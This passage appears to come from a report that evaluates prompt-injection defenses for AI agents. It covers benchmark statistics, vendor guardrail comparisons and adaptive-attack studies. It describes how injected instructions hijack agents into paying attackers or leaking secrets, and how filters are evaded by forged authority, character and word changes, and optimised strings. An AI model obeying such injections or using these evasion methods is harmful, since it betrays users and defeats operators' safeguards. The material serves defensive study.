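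A taxonomy goes out of date more slowly than a set of attacks, because a category as broad as goal hijack also covers methods that nobody has invented yet. An existing guardrail won't necessarily stop those methods, so a vendor's claim to have a control for goal hijack can stay accurate for years while the guardrail catches fewer and fewer of the attacks in circulation.

### Repeated attempts

Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who tries repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a success rate of 1 per cent, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

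This formula can be checked against late-2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which are now dated but cover a wide range of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Anthropic says that Gray Swan took attacks that thousands of experts had refined against leading models and selected those that worked on several of them. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the figures to a separate coding test, but Anthropic ran that test at 1 and 200 attempts and found much lower rates.

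| Attempts | Reported | If attempts were independent | If 37% of cases were immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The real curve is much flatter than independence implies, most likely because some cases are far harder to attack than others. Early attempts succeed on the easy cases, which leaves later attempts with cases where attacks rarely or never work. The last column shows that a simple model can produce this effect. It assumes that 37 per cent of cases resist every attack on offer and that each attempt on the rest succeeds about 7.5 per cent of the time. Two adjustable numbers will fit three figures fairly easily, so the match doesn't prove that the benchmark's cases divide this way.

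Anthropic's July 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.8 provide more direct evidence. Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 7.03 per cent of the attempts succeeded. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, practically none would have withstood all 200 attempts, but 17 did.

Some customers can still face a high risk when the curve is flat. In the two-group example, a customer in the vulnerable group would almost certainly suffer a breach within a hundred attempts, and customers can't tell from the average which group they are in. An attacker who learns from failures may also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because p rises from one attempt to the next.

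Anthropic argues that real attackers usually get fewer chances than its test attackers, because repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a fair point about attacks on a single company, but Anthropic also notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, making only one attempt per victim.

It matters a great deal whether a security vendor counts attempts or scenarios. In September Anthropic used a stronger version of Shade against Claude Opus 5 in the same 40 scenarios. Filters that look for injected instructions cut the share of successful attempts from 90.93 to 18.21 per cent, but at least one of 200 attempts still succeeded in every scenario. A vendor with those results could truthfully say that its filters stopped four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, even though an attacker who kept trying would have succeeded in all 40 scenarios.

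More recent models do much better on Gray Swan's tests. By July 2026 Anthropic had retired the older benchmark because its models were close to the best possible score. On the replacement, which covers only indirect injection, Anthropic's September figures put the attack success rate against Claude Fable 5.1 at 0.1 per cent after one attempt, 0.7 per cent after ten and 1.0 per cent after fifteen. The rate for the best model from another developer was 9.2 per cent after fifteen attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes.

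The two benchmarks use different attacks, so the drop from 4.7 to 0.1 per cent is not a reliable measure of progress. Attackers' success against Fable 5.1 also varied widely by task, which the overall rate does not show. After fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded in 4.1 per cent of cases where the agent operated a graphical interface, 0.3 per cent of coding cases and none of the other tool-use cases. A company whose agents operate desktop software through a graphical interface should plan for the 4.1 per cent rate.

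### What a clean result proves

Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate could still be above zero. When n independent attacks all fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the success rate is p, all n attacks fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the largest p that leaves a 5 per cent chance of this happening, so it satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

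In Anthropic's July test of browser agents, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on in any of 129 scenarios, each attempted ten times. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/129, or 2.3 per cent, on the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed within ten attempts. Dividing by all 1,290 attempts would reduce the bound to 0.23 per cent, but attempts at the same scenario are too similar to count as independent trials.

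A demonstration that blocks one attack per category is weak evidence of resistance. With n = 1, the sample is too small for the rule's approximation, and the exact upper bound on the attack success rate is 95 per cent. To lower the bound to 1 per cent, a vendor needs about 300 trials in a category with no successful attacks, or 3,000 for a list of ten categories.

Even then, the bound holds only for attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. In the same scenarios and set-up, the weaker version of Shade succeeded in 2.68 per cent of its attempts against Opus 5, and the stronger version in 90.93 per cent. Anthropic regards the stronger version as a stress test because Gray Swan trained it on the scenarios it then attacked. But no amount of testing with the weaker version would have predicted the stronger version's success rate. A change of task can matter as much. VentureBeat reports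 that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time in a graphical interface without safeguards.

### A claim that vendors can support

Vendors could fairly object that this standard is impossible to meet. Nobody can test every attack, so no security product can prove that it stops them all.

Some universal claims can be proved if they are narrow enough. For example, a vendor can show by inspecting the code that a particular tool never sends email to addresses outside an approved list. For everything else, a bounded claim is enough. Narisetty and colleagues give a threat model that would serve as a starting point. Their attacker controls at least one source of text that the agent reads, knows how the defense works and can keep adjusting the attack, but can't alter the model or the system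 that enforces the rules.

A vendor could add how many attempts attackers had and how often they succeeded: "We tested version 4.2 with default settings. Attackers of this kind had 100 attempts at each of 300 scenarios, and got the agent to send out private data in six scenarios." Buyers could then judge whether those attackers resemble their own. They could also repeat the test and find the claim false, whereas a vendor can keep claiming to have a control for goal hijack no matter how many times attackers get past it.

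## What scores on fixed attack sets show

Most published scores for defenses against prompt injection come from fixed attack sets, which are collections of attacks that testers choose before the test and don't change in response to the defense. These scores are easy to produce and compare, and many are close to perfect.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

The best-known fixed attacks on agents come with AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, describe four simulated environments: an office suite with email, calendar and files, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Each environment has a list of user tasks and a list of attacker goals, and a test case pairs one of each. A case in the bank runs like this:

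1. The benchmark fills the bank with invented data and gives the agent its tools.
2. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file.
3. A script plants the attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account, in text that the agent must read to do its job.
4. The agent works until it finishes, and its tool calls change the bank's records.
5. Two short programs inspect the result. One checks whether the agent paid the bill, and the other checks whether the attacker got the money.

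The checks are ordinary code because a language model judge would have to read the planted text, and a good injection might fool the judge too.

AgentDojo pairs every user task with every goal in the same environment, which gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases from 97 user tasks. The later version 1.2.1 has more goals in the office suite, and *SecOPD* (2026) counts 560 cases from that suite out of 949 in total. The suite's share of all cases has risen from 38 to 59 per cent, so a vendor that quotes an AgentDojo average should name the version.

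AgentDojo produces three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it still completes the user's task. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is reached. An agent can do both in the same run, for example by paying the user's bill and also sending money to the attacker. In a table in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), an undefended agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed the user's task in 50 per cent of cases and the attacker's in 58 per cent. These figures total more than 100 per cent, so in some cases the agent completed both tasks and the user had little reason to suspect an attack.

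The attack success rate depends heavily on the wording of the planted text. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four wordings on the same agent with the same goals. Three succeeded in 4 to 6 per cent of cases, while the fourth, which posed as an important message from the user, succeeded in 58 per cent. Addressing that message to the wrong model roughly halved its success rate. A vendor that tested only against one of the weaker wordings could report a rate below 6 per cent without any defense.

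Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo so that others could add attacks aimed at particular defenses, not to serve as a fixed test. They warned that it is "extremely easy to build non-robust defenses that thwart any specific attack". But many later papers just report results on the important-message attack.

### Agent Security Bench and newer benchmarks

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests more kinds of attack: direct and indirect injection, poisoned memory, and a backdoor hidden in the system prompt. The tests span ten scenarios and more than 400 tools. An attack counts as successful if the agent uses the attacker's tools. The highest average success rate was 84.3 per cent.

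Much of that success may come from the test's design. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the benchmark adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent didn't choose them. When they let a GPT-4o agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 70 to 9.25 per cent. They also found that the tools return the same canned answers to any request, so an agent can get full marks for usefulness by calling every tool. They advise against using the benchmark's numbers in future, which seems right for any claim about how often attacks succeed.

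AgentDojo had faults too. In some cases the planted text overwrote the amounts on a bill, so the agent couldn't pay it even if it ignored the attacker. Fixing this fault and some overly strict checks raised an undefended agent's utility under attack from 61 to 72 per cent.

A deeper problem is that AgentDojo's tasks are too simple. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. It also reports that outside content in existing benchmarks rarely contains helpful instructions, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. A filter can therefore score well on them by removing every instruction it finds. AgentDyn has 60 longer tasks and 560 security cases, and every task requires the agent to follow at least one legitimate instruction from outside content.

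Some filters that looked strong on AgentDojo failed badly on this test. With a filter from the vendor Protect AI, attackers succeeded against a GPT-4o agent in 0.85 per cent of cases, but the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks, compared with 53 per cent without the filter. An agent that does nothing is hard to attack, so a ranking based on attack success rate alone would put this product near the top.

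Two other benchmarks appeared in 2026. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) has 50 simulated environments. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates new attacks for each defense, which raised the attack success rate against one filter from zero to 28 per cent. Neither these benchmarks nor AgentDyn has replaced AgentDojo. *SecPO* (October 2026), for example, uses AgentDojo, AgentDyn and DTap.

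### False alarms on ordinary traffic

Guardrail tests often leave out the agent. The tester sends the guardrail a list of malicious and harmless texts and records which it blocks. The false negative rate is the share of malicious texts it lets through, and recall is the share it blocks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it blocks, and the true negative rate is the share it lets through.

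Attacks usually make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. Suppose a guardrail has a recall of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, and a company's agents read 100,000 emails, pages and documents a day, 100 of which contain an attack.

| | Test set | One day's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious texts | 500 | 100 |
| Harmless texts | 500 | 99,900 |
| Attacks blocked | 475 | 95 |
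| Harmless texts blocked | 25 | 4,995 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 95% | 1.9% |

The guardrail is equally accurate in both columns, but in use 98 of every 100 blocks are mistakes. Staff who review them will soon stop looking carefully. Mistaken blocks also disrupt agents' work, because one task can involve many texts. If an agent reads 20 harmless texts per task and the errors are independent, the guardrail will wrongly block at least one of them in 64 per cent of tasks (1 − 0.95^20). With a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, that falls to 2 per cent of tasks, and about half of all blocks are correct.

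Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested an injection detector on a benchmark of customer service conversations. The detector reduced the attack success rate from 56 per cent to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 52 to 7 per cent. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports that another detector caught 99.8 per cent of malicious texts but wrongly flagged 82.4 per cent of harmless ones. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99.8 per cent figure without mentioning the false alarms.

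### A vendor's test of four guardrails

In April 2026 the Beijing company Caizhi Tech published *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares the company's own product, DKnownAI Guard, with guardrails from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. The comparison used 1,018 items drawn at random from eight public datasets. People relabelled each item, marking 852 as harmful and 166 as acceptable.

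| | AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Azure Content Safety | DKnownAI Guard | Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items blocked (of 852) | 743 (87.2%) | 715 (83.9%) | 822 (96.5%) | 812 (95.3%) |
| Acceptable items wrongly blocked (of 166) | 17 (10.2%) | 24 (14.5%) | 16 (9.6%) | 21 (12.7%) |

DKnownAI Guard had the highest recall and the highest true negative rate, but both leads were small. It blocked ten more harmful items than Lakera Guard and wrongly blocked one fewer acceptable item than Amazon's product. The test had only 166 acceptable items, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for DKnownAI Guard's true negative rate runs from about 85 to 94 per cent, which includes the results of all four products. DKnownAI Guard and Lakera Guard led the other two products in recall by a much larger margin, which chance is unlikely to explain.

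The company that won also chose the datasets, supplied the labels and decided what counted as a block. Each of these choices could have affected the result:

- **Datasets.** One of the eight, CSSBench, tests attack patterns specific to Chinese, which may favor a Chinese product. Several others are largely about harmful content such as hate speech and violence. The list names indirect injection for only one dataset and tool abuse for none, although both are among the threats the company set out to test.
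- **Labels.** The original compilers had marked every item as malicious or harmful, and the company's reviewers overruled them on 166. Li and colleagues don't report how often two reviewers agreed.
- **Thresholds.** Azure's product counted as blocking an item if it found any harmful content above the lowest severity. Lakera's counted only if it reported high confidence. A different setting could have given either product more blocks or fewer false alarms.

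The 166 acceptable items are also a poor sample of ordinary traffic, because they came from collections of attacks and the company describes them as borderline cases that share features with harmful text. The false positive rates of around 10 per cent are probably much higher than a customer would see on normal email. The company makes the same point, saying the weaker results reflect the data "rather than a deficiency in the guardrails themselves", but a few lines later it treats Azure's result as evidence of a common deficiency in guardrails.

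No agent took part in the test, so it provides little evidence about how well a product protects an agent's actions. In the hotel example, a test like this would show whether a guardrail flags the planted sentence when someone submits it. It wouldn't show whether the installed product checks web pages before the agent reads them, or whether the agent would have obeyed the sentence or could have sent the email. Microsoft's injection detector could have scored normally on this test even though nothing called it before the agent acted.

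Testers can measure more by putting the guardrail inside a working agent. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that checks each step before the agent uses a tool. Its evaluation on AgentDojo reports how often attacks succeed and how many user tasks the agent still completes.

### PromptArmor's near-perfect score

The research defense PromptArmor (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows how good results on fixed attack sets can be. It uses an ordinary language model as a guard, which checks each tool result for injected instructions before the agent reads it. If the guard finds one, it copies out the instruction, and a program deletes the matching words. The agent then continues with the cleaned text.

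The researchers ran each of the 629 AgentDojo cases with four attack wordings and counted the attack as successful if any of the four worked. Attacks succeeded against an undefended agent using GPT-4.1 in 54.53 per cent of cases.

| Guard model | False positive rate | False negative rate | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 51.4% | 6.84% |
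| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 68.7% | 0.47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 72.0% | 0.00% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 76.4% | 0.08% |

The agent also completed more user tasks under attack with the three newer guards than with no defense. Deleting only the suspicious words lets the agent continue, whereas a filter that discards the whole document often removes something the agent needs.

This is strong evidence that PromptArmor stops those four wordings, but weak evidence that it stops others. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who were promoting a rival defense, tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo's Slack cases. A standard AgentDojo attack succeeded in 8 per cent of cases. Seven templates of their own, which disguised the instruction as harmless background information, succeeded in a further 64 per cent. These templates were also a fixed set, so the result didn't depend on studying PromptArmor's responses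 and adjusting the attack. Attackers who do that can break many other high-scoring defenses.

### How a good score can mislead

A guardrail can score well because its makers trained it on the test. Every dataset in the DKnownAI comparison is public, so any of the four vendors could have used the same attacks to build its product. Training on different texts from the same dataset can also raise a guardrail's score. Fomin, who works at Zenity, trained detectors on 18 public datasets and measured the chance that a detector would rate a random malicious text as more suspicious than a random harmless one. This was 0.996 when the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, and 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. Accuracy on one dataset fell from 94.5 to 69.1 per cent.

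The likely reason is that datasets have recognizable styles. Another of Fomin's classifiers correctly identified which dataset a text came from 96.6 per cent of the time. Eleven of the datasets each contained only malicious texts or only harmless ones, so a detector could classify their texts correctly just by recognizing the source. It could learn to treat anything formatted like an old corporate email as safe, and then miss attacks in emails that look like that.

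*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), written by the developer of an open-source detection tool, reports a more extreme case. One of the tool's detectors had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on artificial attacks made for the project, but scored 0.000 on 50 business documents that hadn't influenced the design. F1 combines recall with the share of alerts that are correct. The combined tool still scored 0.815, so other detectors made up for much of the failure.

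Shi and colleagues checked whether GPT-4.1 had memorized AgentDojo by giving it the beginning of each test item and comparing its continuation with the real one. Only 3.5 per cent of the continuations were very similar. This makes word-for-word memorization unlikely, but the model could still have learned what well-known injections generally look like.

A security product can also get credit for model refusals, in which the underlying model declines the malicious instruction without any action by the product. AgentDyn's results for Prompt Guard 2, a free filter from Meta, show how much this matters.

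| Agent's model | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, with filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 27.2% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 14.5% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 8.2% | 31% |

The filter reduced successful attacks by a little under a third on each of these models. But if one vendor published only the Claude figure and another published only the GPT-4o figure, the first vendor's product would appear three times as good, so the attack success rate without the product has to appear next to the rate with it. A fourth model, Llama 3.3 70B, completed so few ordinary tasks that its results are hard to interpret.

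A low attack success rate on a public attack set may reflect the underlying model rather than the security product, especially if the model is new. Li and colleagues focused on older models in AgentDyn because developers have probably trained recent ones on the standard attack wordings. If a model already resists 99 per cent of a public set, a vendor can report a 1 per cent attack success rate for a product that does nothing. Weak models can also produce low rates. In the original AgentDojo tests, attackers succeeded against Command R+ in under 1 per cent of cases, but the model completed only a quarter of ordinary tasks and may often have failed at the attacker's task for the same reasons.

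Testers can also tune a detector to the test. Most detectors score each text and block those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless texts. When a language model acts as the detector, changing the wording of its instructions has a similar effect. Fomin tried four sets of instructions on one model. The share of indirect injections it caught ranged from 11 to 93 per cent, and its false positive rate ranged from 1.4 to 18.9 per cent. A vendor that tries many settings on a public test and publishes the best result has partly fitted its product to that test. One remedy, which *Confidently Wrong* (2026) adopts from earlier work, is to set a single threshold that gives a low false positive rate and use it for every dataset.

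Finally, an attack set may have no tests for many of the categories a vendor claims to cover. AgentDojo tests only indirect injection, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Its cases relate mainly to two of OWASP's ten agentic risks, goal hijack and tool misuse. They don't test whether a product can detect a compromised plug-in, a forged message between agents or an agent that goes wrong with no attacker involved. Some products can't run the relevant tests at all. Fomin left the agent attacks blank for two of Meta's guardrails because they accept only plain text and can't represent an agent's tools. If a vendor leaves such categories out of its average, its product gets a higher score than if they were counted as failures.

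### What fixed sets do well

A fixed set lets testers compare products on equal terms. If testers run two guardrails on the same cases, with the same model and attack wording, differences in their scores mostly come from the guardrails. In the PromptArmor tests, for instance, six other defenses were run against the same AgentDojo attacks. One that marks outside text with special symbols left the attack success rate at 51.5 per cent, barely below the 54.5 per cent with no defense. A buyer couldn't learn this from separate tests in which each vendor picked its own attacks.

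Fixed sets are also good for regression testing, which means repeating the same test after each change to check that nothing has got worse. Running all 629 security cases cost about $35 with GPT-4o in 2024, so a vendor could afford to do it for every release. Repeat tests in Munirathinam's project showed that a new detector raised the tool's F1 score on one dataset from 0.033 to 0.378 without adding any false positives there. On a second dataset of 339 harmless texts that contain words typical of attacks, the detector added ten false positives, which raised the rate from 0.9 to 3.8 per cent.

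Fixed attack sets are probably most useful to a buyer for exposing products that fail against well-known attacks. If the test is sound, a low score has far fewer possible explanations than a high one. In the PromptArmor comparison, a detector called DataSentinel missed 49 per cent of contaminated texts. Protect AI's detector caught only 8 per cent of the indirect injections in Fomin's collection. Attackers can download those attacks too, and they wouldn't need to adapt them.

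## What experiments with adaptive attackers found

An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted to defeat a particular defense. Testing with a fixed set of attacks shows whether known attacks get through, while an adaptive tester keeps changing the attack until it works or the budget runs out. Researchers studying image classifiers came to insist on adaptive testing after years of seeing published defenses fail.

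### Lessons from image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer, with changes too small for a person to notice. Attackers usually find one by calculating the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel slightly to increase the classifier's error the most. They make those changes, recalculate, and repeat hundreds or thousands of times.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven of them merely made the gradient useless, so the standard attack got lost even though adversarial examples still existed. Some, for example, put a cleaning step g in front of the classifier f, and nobody could calculate a gradient through g. But a cleaned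 image g(x) looks almost the same as the original x. The attacker can therefore run the image through g as usual and treat g as if it did nothing when calculating the gradient:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

The approximation is rough, but it works over many steps. With this and two related techniques, Athalye and his co-authors defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. They reduced the accuracy of five of the seven classifiers to 5 per cent or less.

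The other two defenses used adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacks generated against it. The better one kept 47 per cent accuracy under attack, so a defense can partly survive an adaptive test. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training is still effective but scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against other types of attack.

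By 2020 nearly every paper proposing a defense against adversarial examples included adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took thirteen such defenses from leading conferences and broke all of them. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that defeated some earlier defense, without adapting it to the new one. The team concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and need tailoring to each defense. They picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field. But it does mean that a vendor's claim to have run adaptive tests is worth little unless the vendor also says who attacked the product and how hard they tried.

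### Twelve defenses and four ways to attack them

The largest experiment of this kind on language models is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, first released in October 2025 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Its fourteen authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Carlini and Tramèr from the image research. They attacked twelve defenses of four types:

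- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can recognize it, sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text, and RPO adds specially optimised wording to the prompt.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign change the model itself so that it resists attacks.
- **Filters.** These are Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's commercial service Model Armor.
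- **Secrets.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and raises an alarm if the key doesn't come back. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from planted text.

The original papers on most of the twelve defenses reported attack success rates near zero. RPO and Circuit Breakers are defenses against jailbreaks, in which users try to get prohibited answers from a model, and the rest are defenses against prompt injection.

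All four attack methods generate attempts, score them, and use the best ones to generate more. The gradient method adapts the technique from image research to text. In the reinforcement learning method, an attacker model gets five tries in each of 32 sessions per case, and training then makes it more likely to produce whatever scored well. In the search method, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another grades the results from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries per case. The fourth method was a contest in which people attacked agents in 40 challenges for $20,000 in prizes.

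The search attack produced the most comparable results. The table shows them for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 80 cases from AgentDojo. The fixed attack uses AgentDojo's important-message wording. The median number of queries is calculated only from cases where the search succeeded.

| Defense | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries needed | Ordinary tasks completed |
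|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard both stopped the fixed attack every time, but the search attack beat them in most cases. PIGuard resisted the search attack best, but with PIGuard the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as with no defense.

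The fixed attack never succeeded against a second model, GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so any of these products would have had a perfect score on that test. The search attack succeeded in 75 per cent of cases with no defense and in 47 to 81 per cent with one.

Other attack methods did as well or better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo, and the search attack raised it to 96 per cent. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with more than 80 per cent accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

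The filters failed partly because many successful injections read like ordinary office notes about a new procedure or a record that needs updating. Nasr and colleagues point out that a filter couldn't flag these without also flagging many more harmless texts.

People won every challenge in the contest. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search method attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favors people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Still, the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent, which is also more than the search. Testing a defense only with automated attacks may therefore make it look stronger than it is.

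A larger contest also found that people could hijack every model they attacked. Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. Contestants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing. The published success rates are for models, so they don't measure how much a separate security product would have helped.

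### Attackers with full access

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on 100 cases. The defenses included detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of outside text and extra training. The attacker had white-box access, which means it could see inside the model and the defense, including all their numerical weights.

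The attacker adds a string of characters, S, to the planted instruction and uses gradients to improve it. To get past a detector, the string has to do two jobs at once, so the attacker looks for the S that minimizes

α × L_attack + (1 − α) × L_detect

L_attack is low when the agent is likely to use the attacker's tool, and L_detect is low when the detector is likely to classify the text as harmless. The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances the two. Other defenses required different methods. To defeat paraphrasing, for example, the attacker optimised one string to control the agent and another to make the paraphraser reproduce the first.

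The adapted attacks beat every defense in more than half the cases. The original attacks had succeeded only 9 per cent of the time against an undefended agent built on Llama 3 8B, so the adapted attacks worked far better against that agent with defenses than the original ones had without them. Protect AI's detector caught 61 per cent of the original attacks, but only 1 per cent of the adapted ones on one agent and 10 per cent on the other.

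The experiment shows that a detector can lose nearly all its accuracy when an attacker optimises against it directly. But its numbers are a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed against a current product, because both agents ran on small models that were already dated in 2025 and few real attackers can see inside a vendor's system.

### Learning and repetition

An adaptive attacker usually makes many attempts, and some might succeed by luck. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested how much the attacker gains from learning. The attacker is a language model that sees its previous attempts, the replies and the scores. The defender is another model, which receives each attempt as a new conversation. In one of the 21 scenarios, the defender audits suppliers and the attacker tries to get a high audit score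 for a particular company. The attacker has up to 15 rounds.

| Defending model | Success in first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

All three models would have looked almost perfectly safe in a test that stopped after one round, but the attackers' success rate was still rising at round 15.

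In three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues also tried an attacker that couldn't see its earlier attempts. It lost all 36 contests. An attacker that could see them won 13 of 36 with the same number of attempts, so success in those scenarios depended on learning from failure. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) also changes one condition at a time, and presents an adaptive method from a study of 14 models.

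The gap between the first and fifteenth rounds depends partly on the benchmark's design. Its developers revised the scenarios so attacks could succeed over several rounds, and removed some of the reasons an attack might work immediately or never. The defenders also had no tools and no separate security product.

Results differed widely by type of attack, which the overall rates don't show. In a follow-up with 60 contests per model, Claude Opus 4.6 revealed a protected password or similar secret in 30, compared with 3 for Gemini. But Gemini accepted forged authority in 26 of 60 contests and Opus in none. Adding a paragraph that told the models to trust the original task over later contradictions stopped all the observed forged-authority attacks in two scenarios. It didn't reduce leaks of secrets, which occurred in 18 of 45 contests both with and without it. A vendor could therefore get a perfect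 result by demonstrating that paragraph only against forged authority.

### Guardrails tested on their own

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, attacked six guardrails, including Microsoft's commercial Azure Prompt Shield. Four of the five authors work for Mindgard, a security firm, and all five have posts at Lancaster University. One of their two methods changed the characters in an attack but kept the text readable to a language model. The other replaced or misspelled the words that most influenced the detector's verdict, using its responses to decide what to change next.

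The table shows how often altered injections got past five of the guardrails, averaged over twelve character techniques and eight word techniques. It leaves out the sixth guardrail, which detects only jailbreaks.

| Guardrail | Evaded by changing characters | Evaded by changing words |
|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 88% | 15% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 77% | 95% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 72% | 63% |
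| Meta Prompt Guard | 70% | 3% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 20% | 68% |

Meta's guardrail was by far the best against changes to wording but one of the weaker ones against changes to characters. Protect AI's second version had the opposite strengths. Either company could have claimed its product was robust by publishing only the results for the type of change it handled well.

Hackett and colleagues used the same character techniques against every guardrail, so that half of the experiment was a fixed set of unusual attacks. This was still useful, because the most successful technique got every injection past the guardrails. The other half, which changed words, was adaptive. In both halves, the researchers counted an attack as successful if the guardrail classified it as harmless, without checking whether an agent then did what the attacker wanted. The rates of real harm would therefore be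 lower if some altered texts no longer worked as attacks. The researchers began telling the vendors about the techniques in February 2024, so some may have fixed their products since.

### Were the targets only prototypes?

The experiments tested commercial products as well as research prototypes, so a vendor who replied that academics broke academic defenses would be only partly right. MELON, StruQ and Data Sentinel came from research papers, and Zhan's team built simple versions of several defenses themselves. Azure Prompt Shield and Model Armor, however, are commercial services, and companies can download and install the detectors from Meta and Protect AI. The commercial products did no better than the research prototypes. In the Gemini tests, the search attack succeeded more often against Model Armor than against PIGuard.

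The experiments don't cover the whole market. For instance, none attacked Lakera's guardrail or Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Nasr's team also left out defenses that lock in the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because planted text couldn't change the plan, so the attack would fail by design in most of their test cases. Their results are therefore strong evidence about filters, prompts and model training, but no evidence about products that restrict an agent's actions.

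Many of the models are also old, but Anthropic's September tests with the newer Claude Opus 5 had similar results. The filters stopped most attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, yet a persistent attacker still got through in every scenario.

### Did the attackers have unrealistic advantages?

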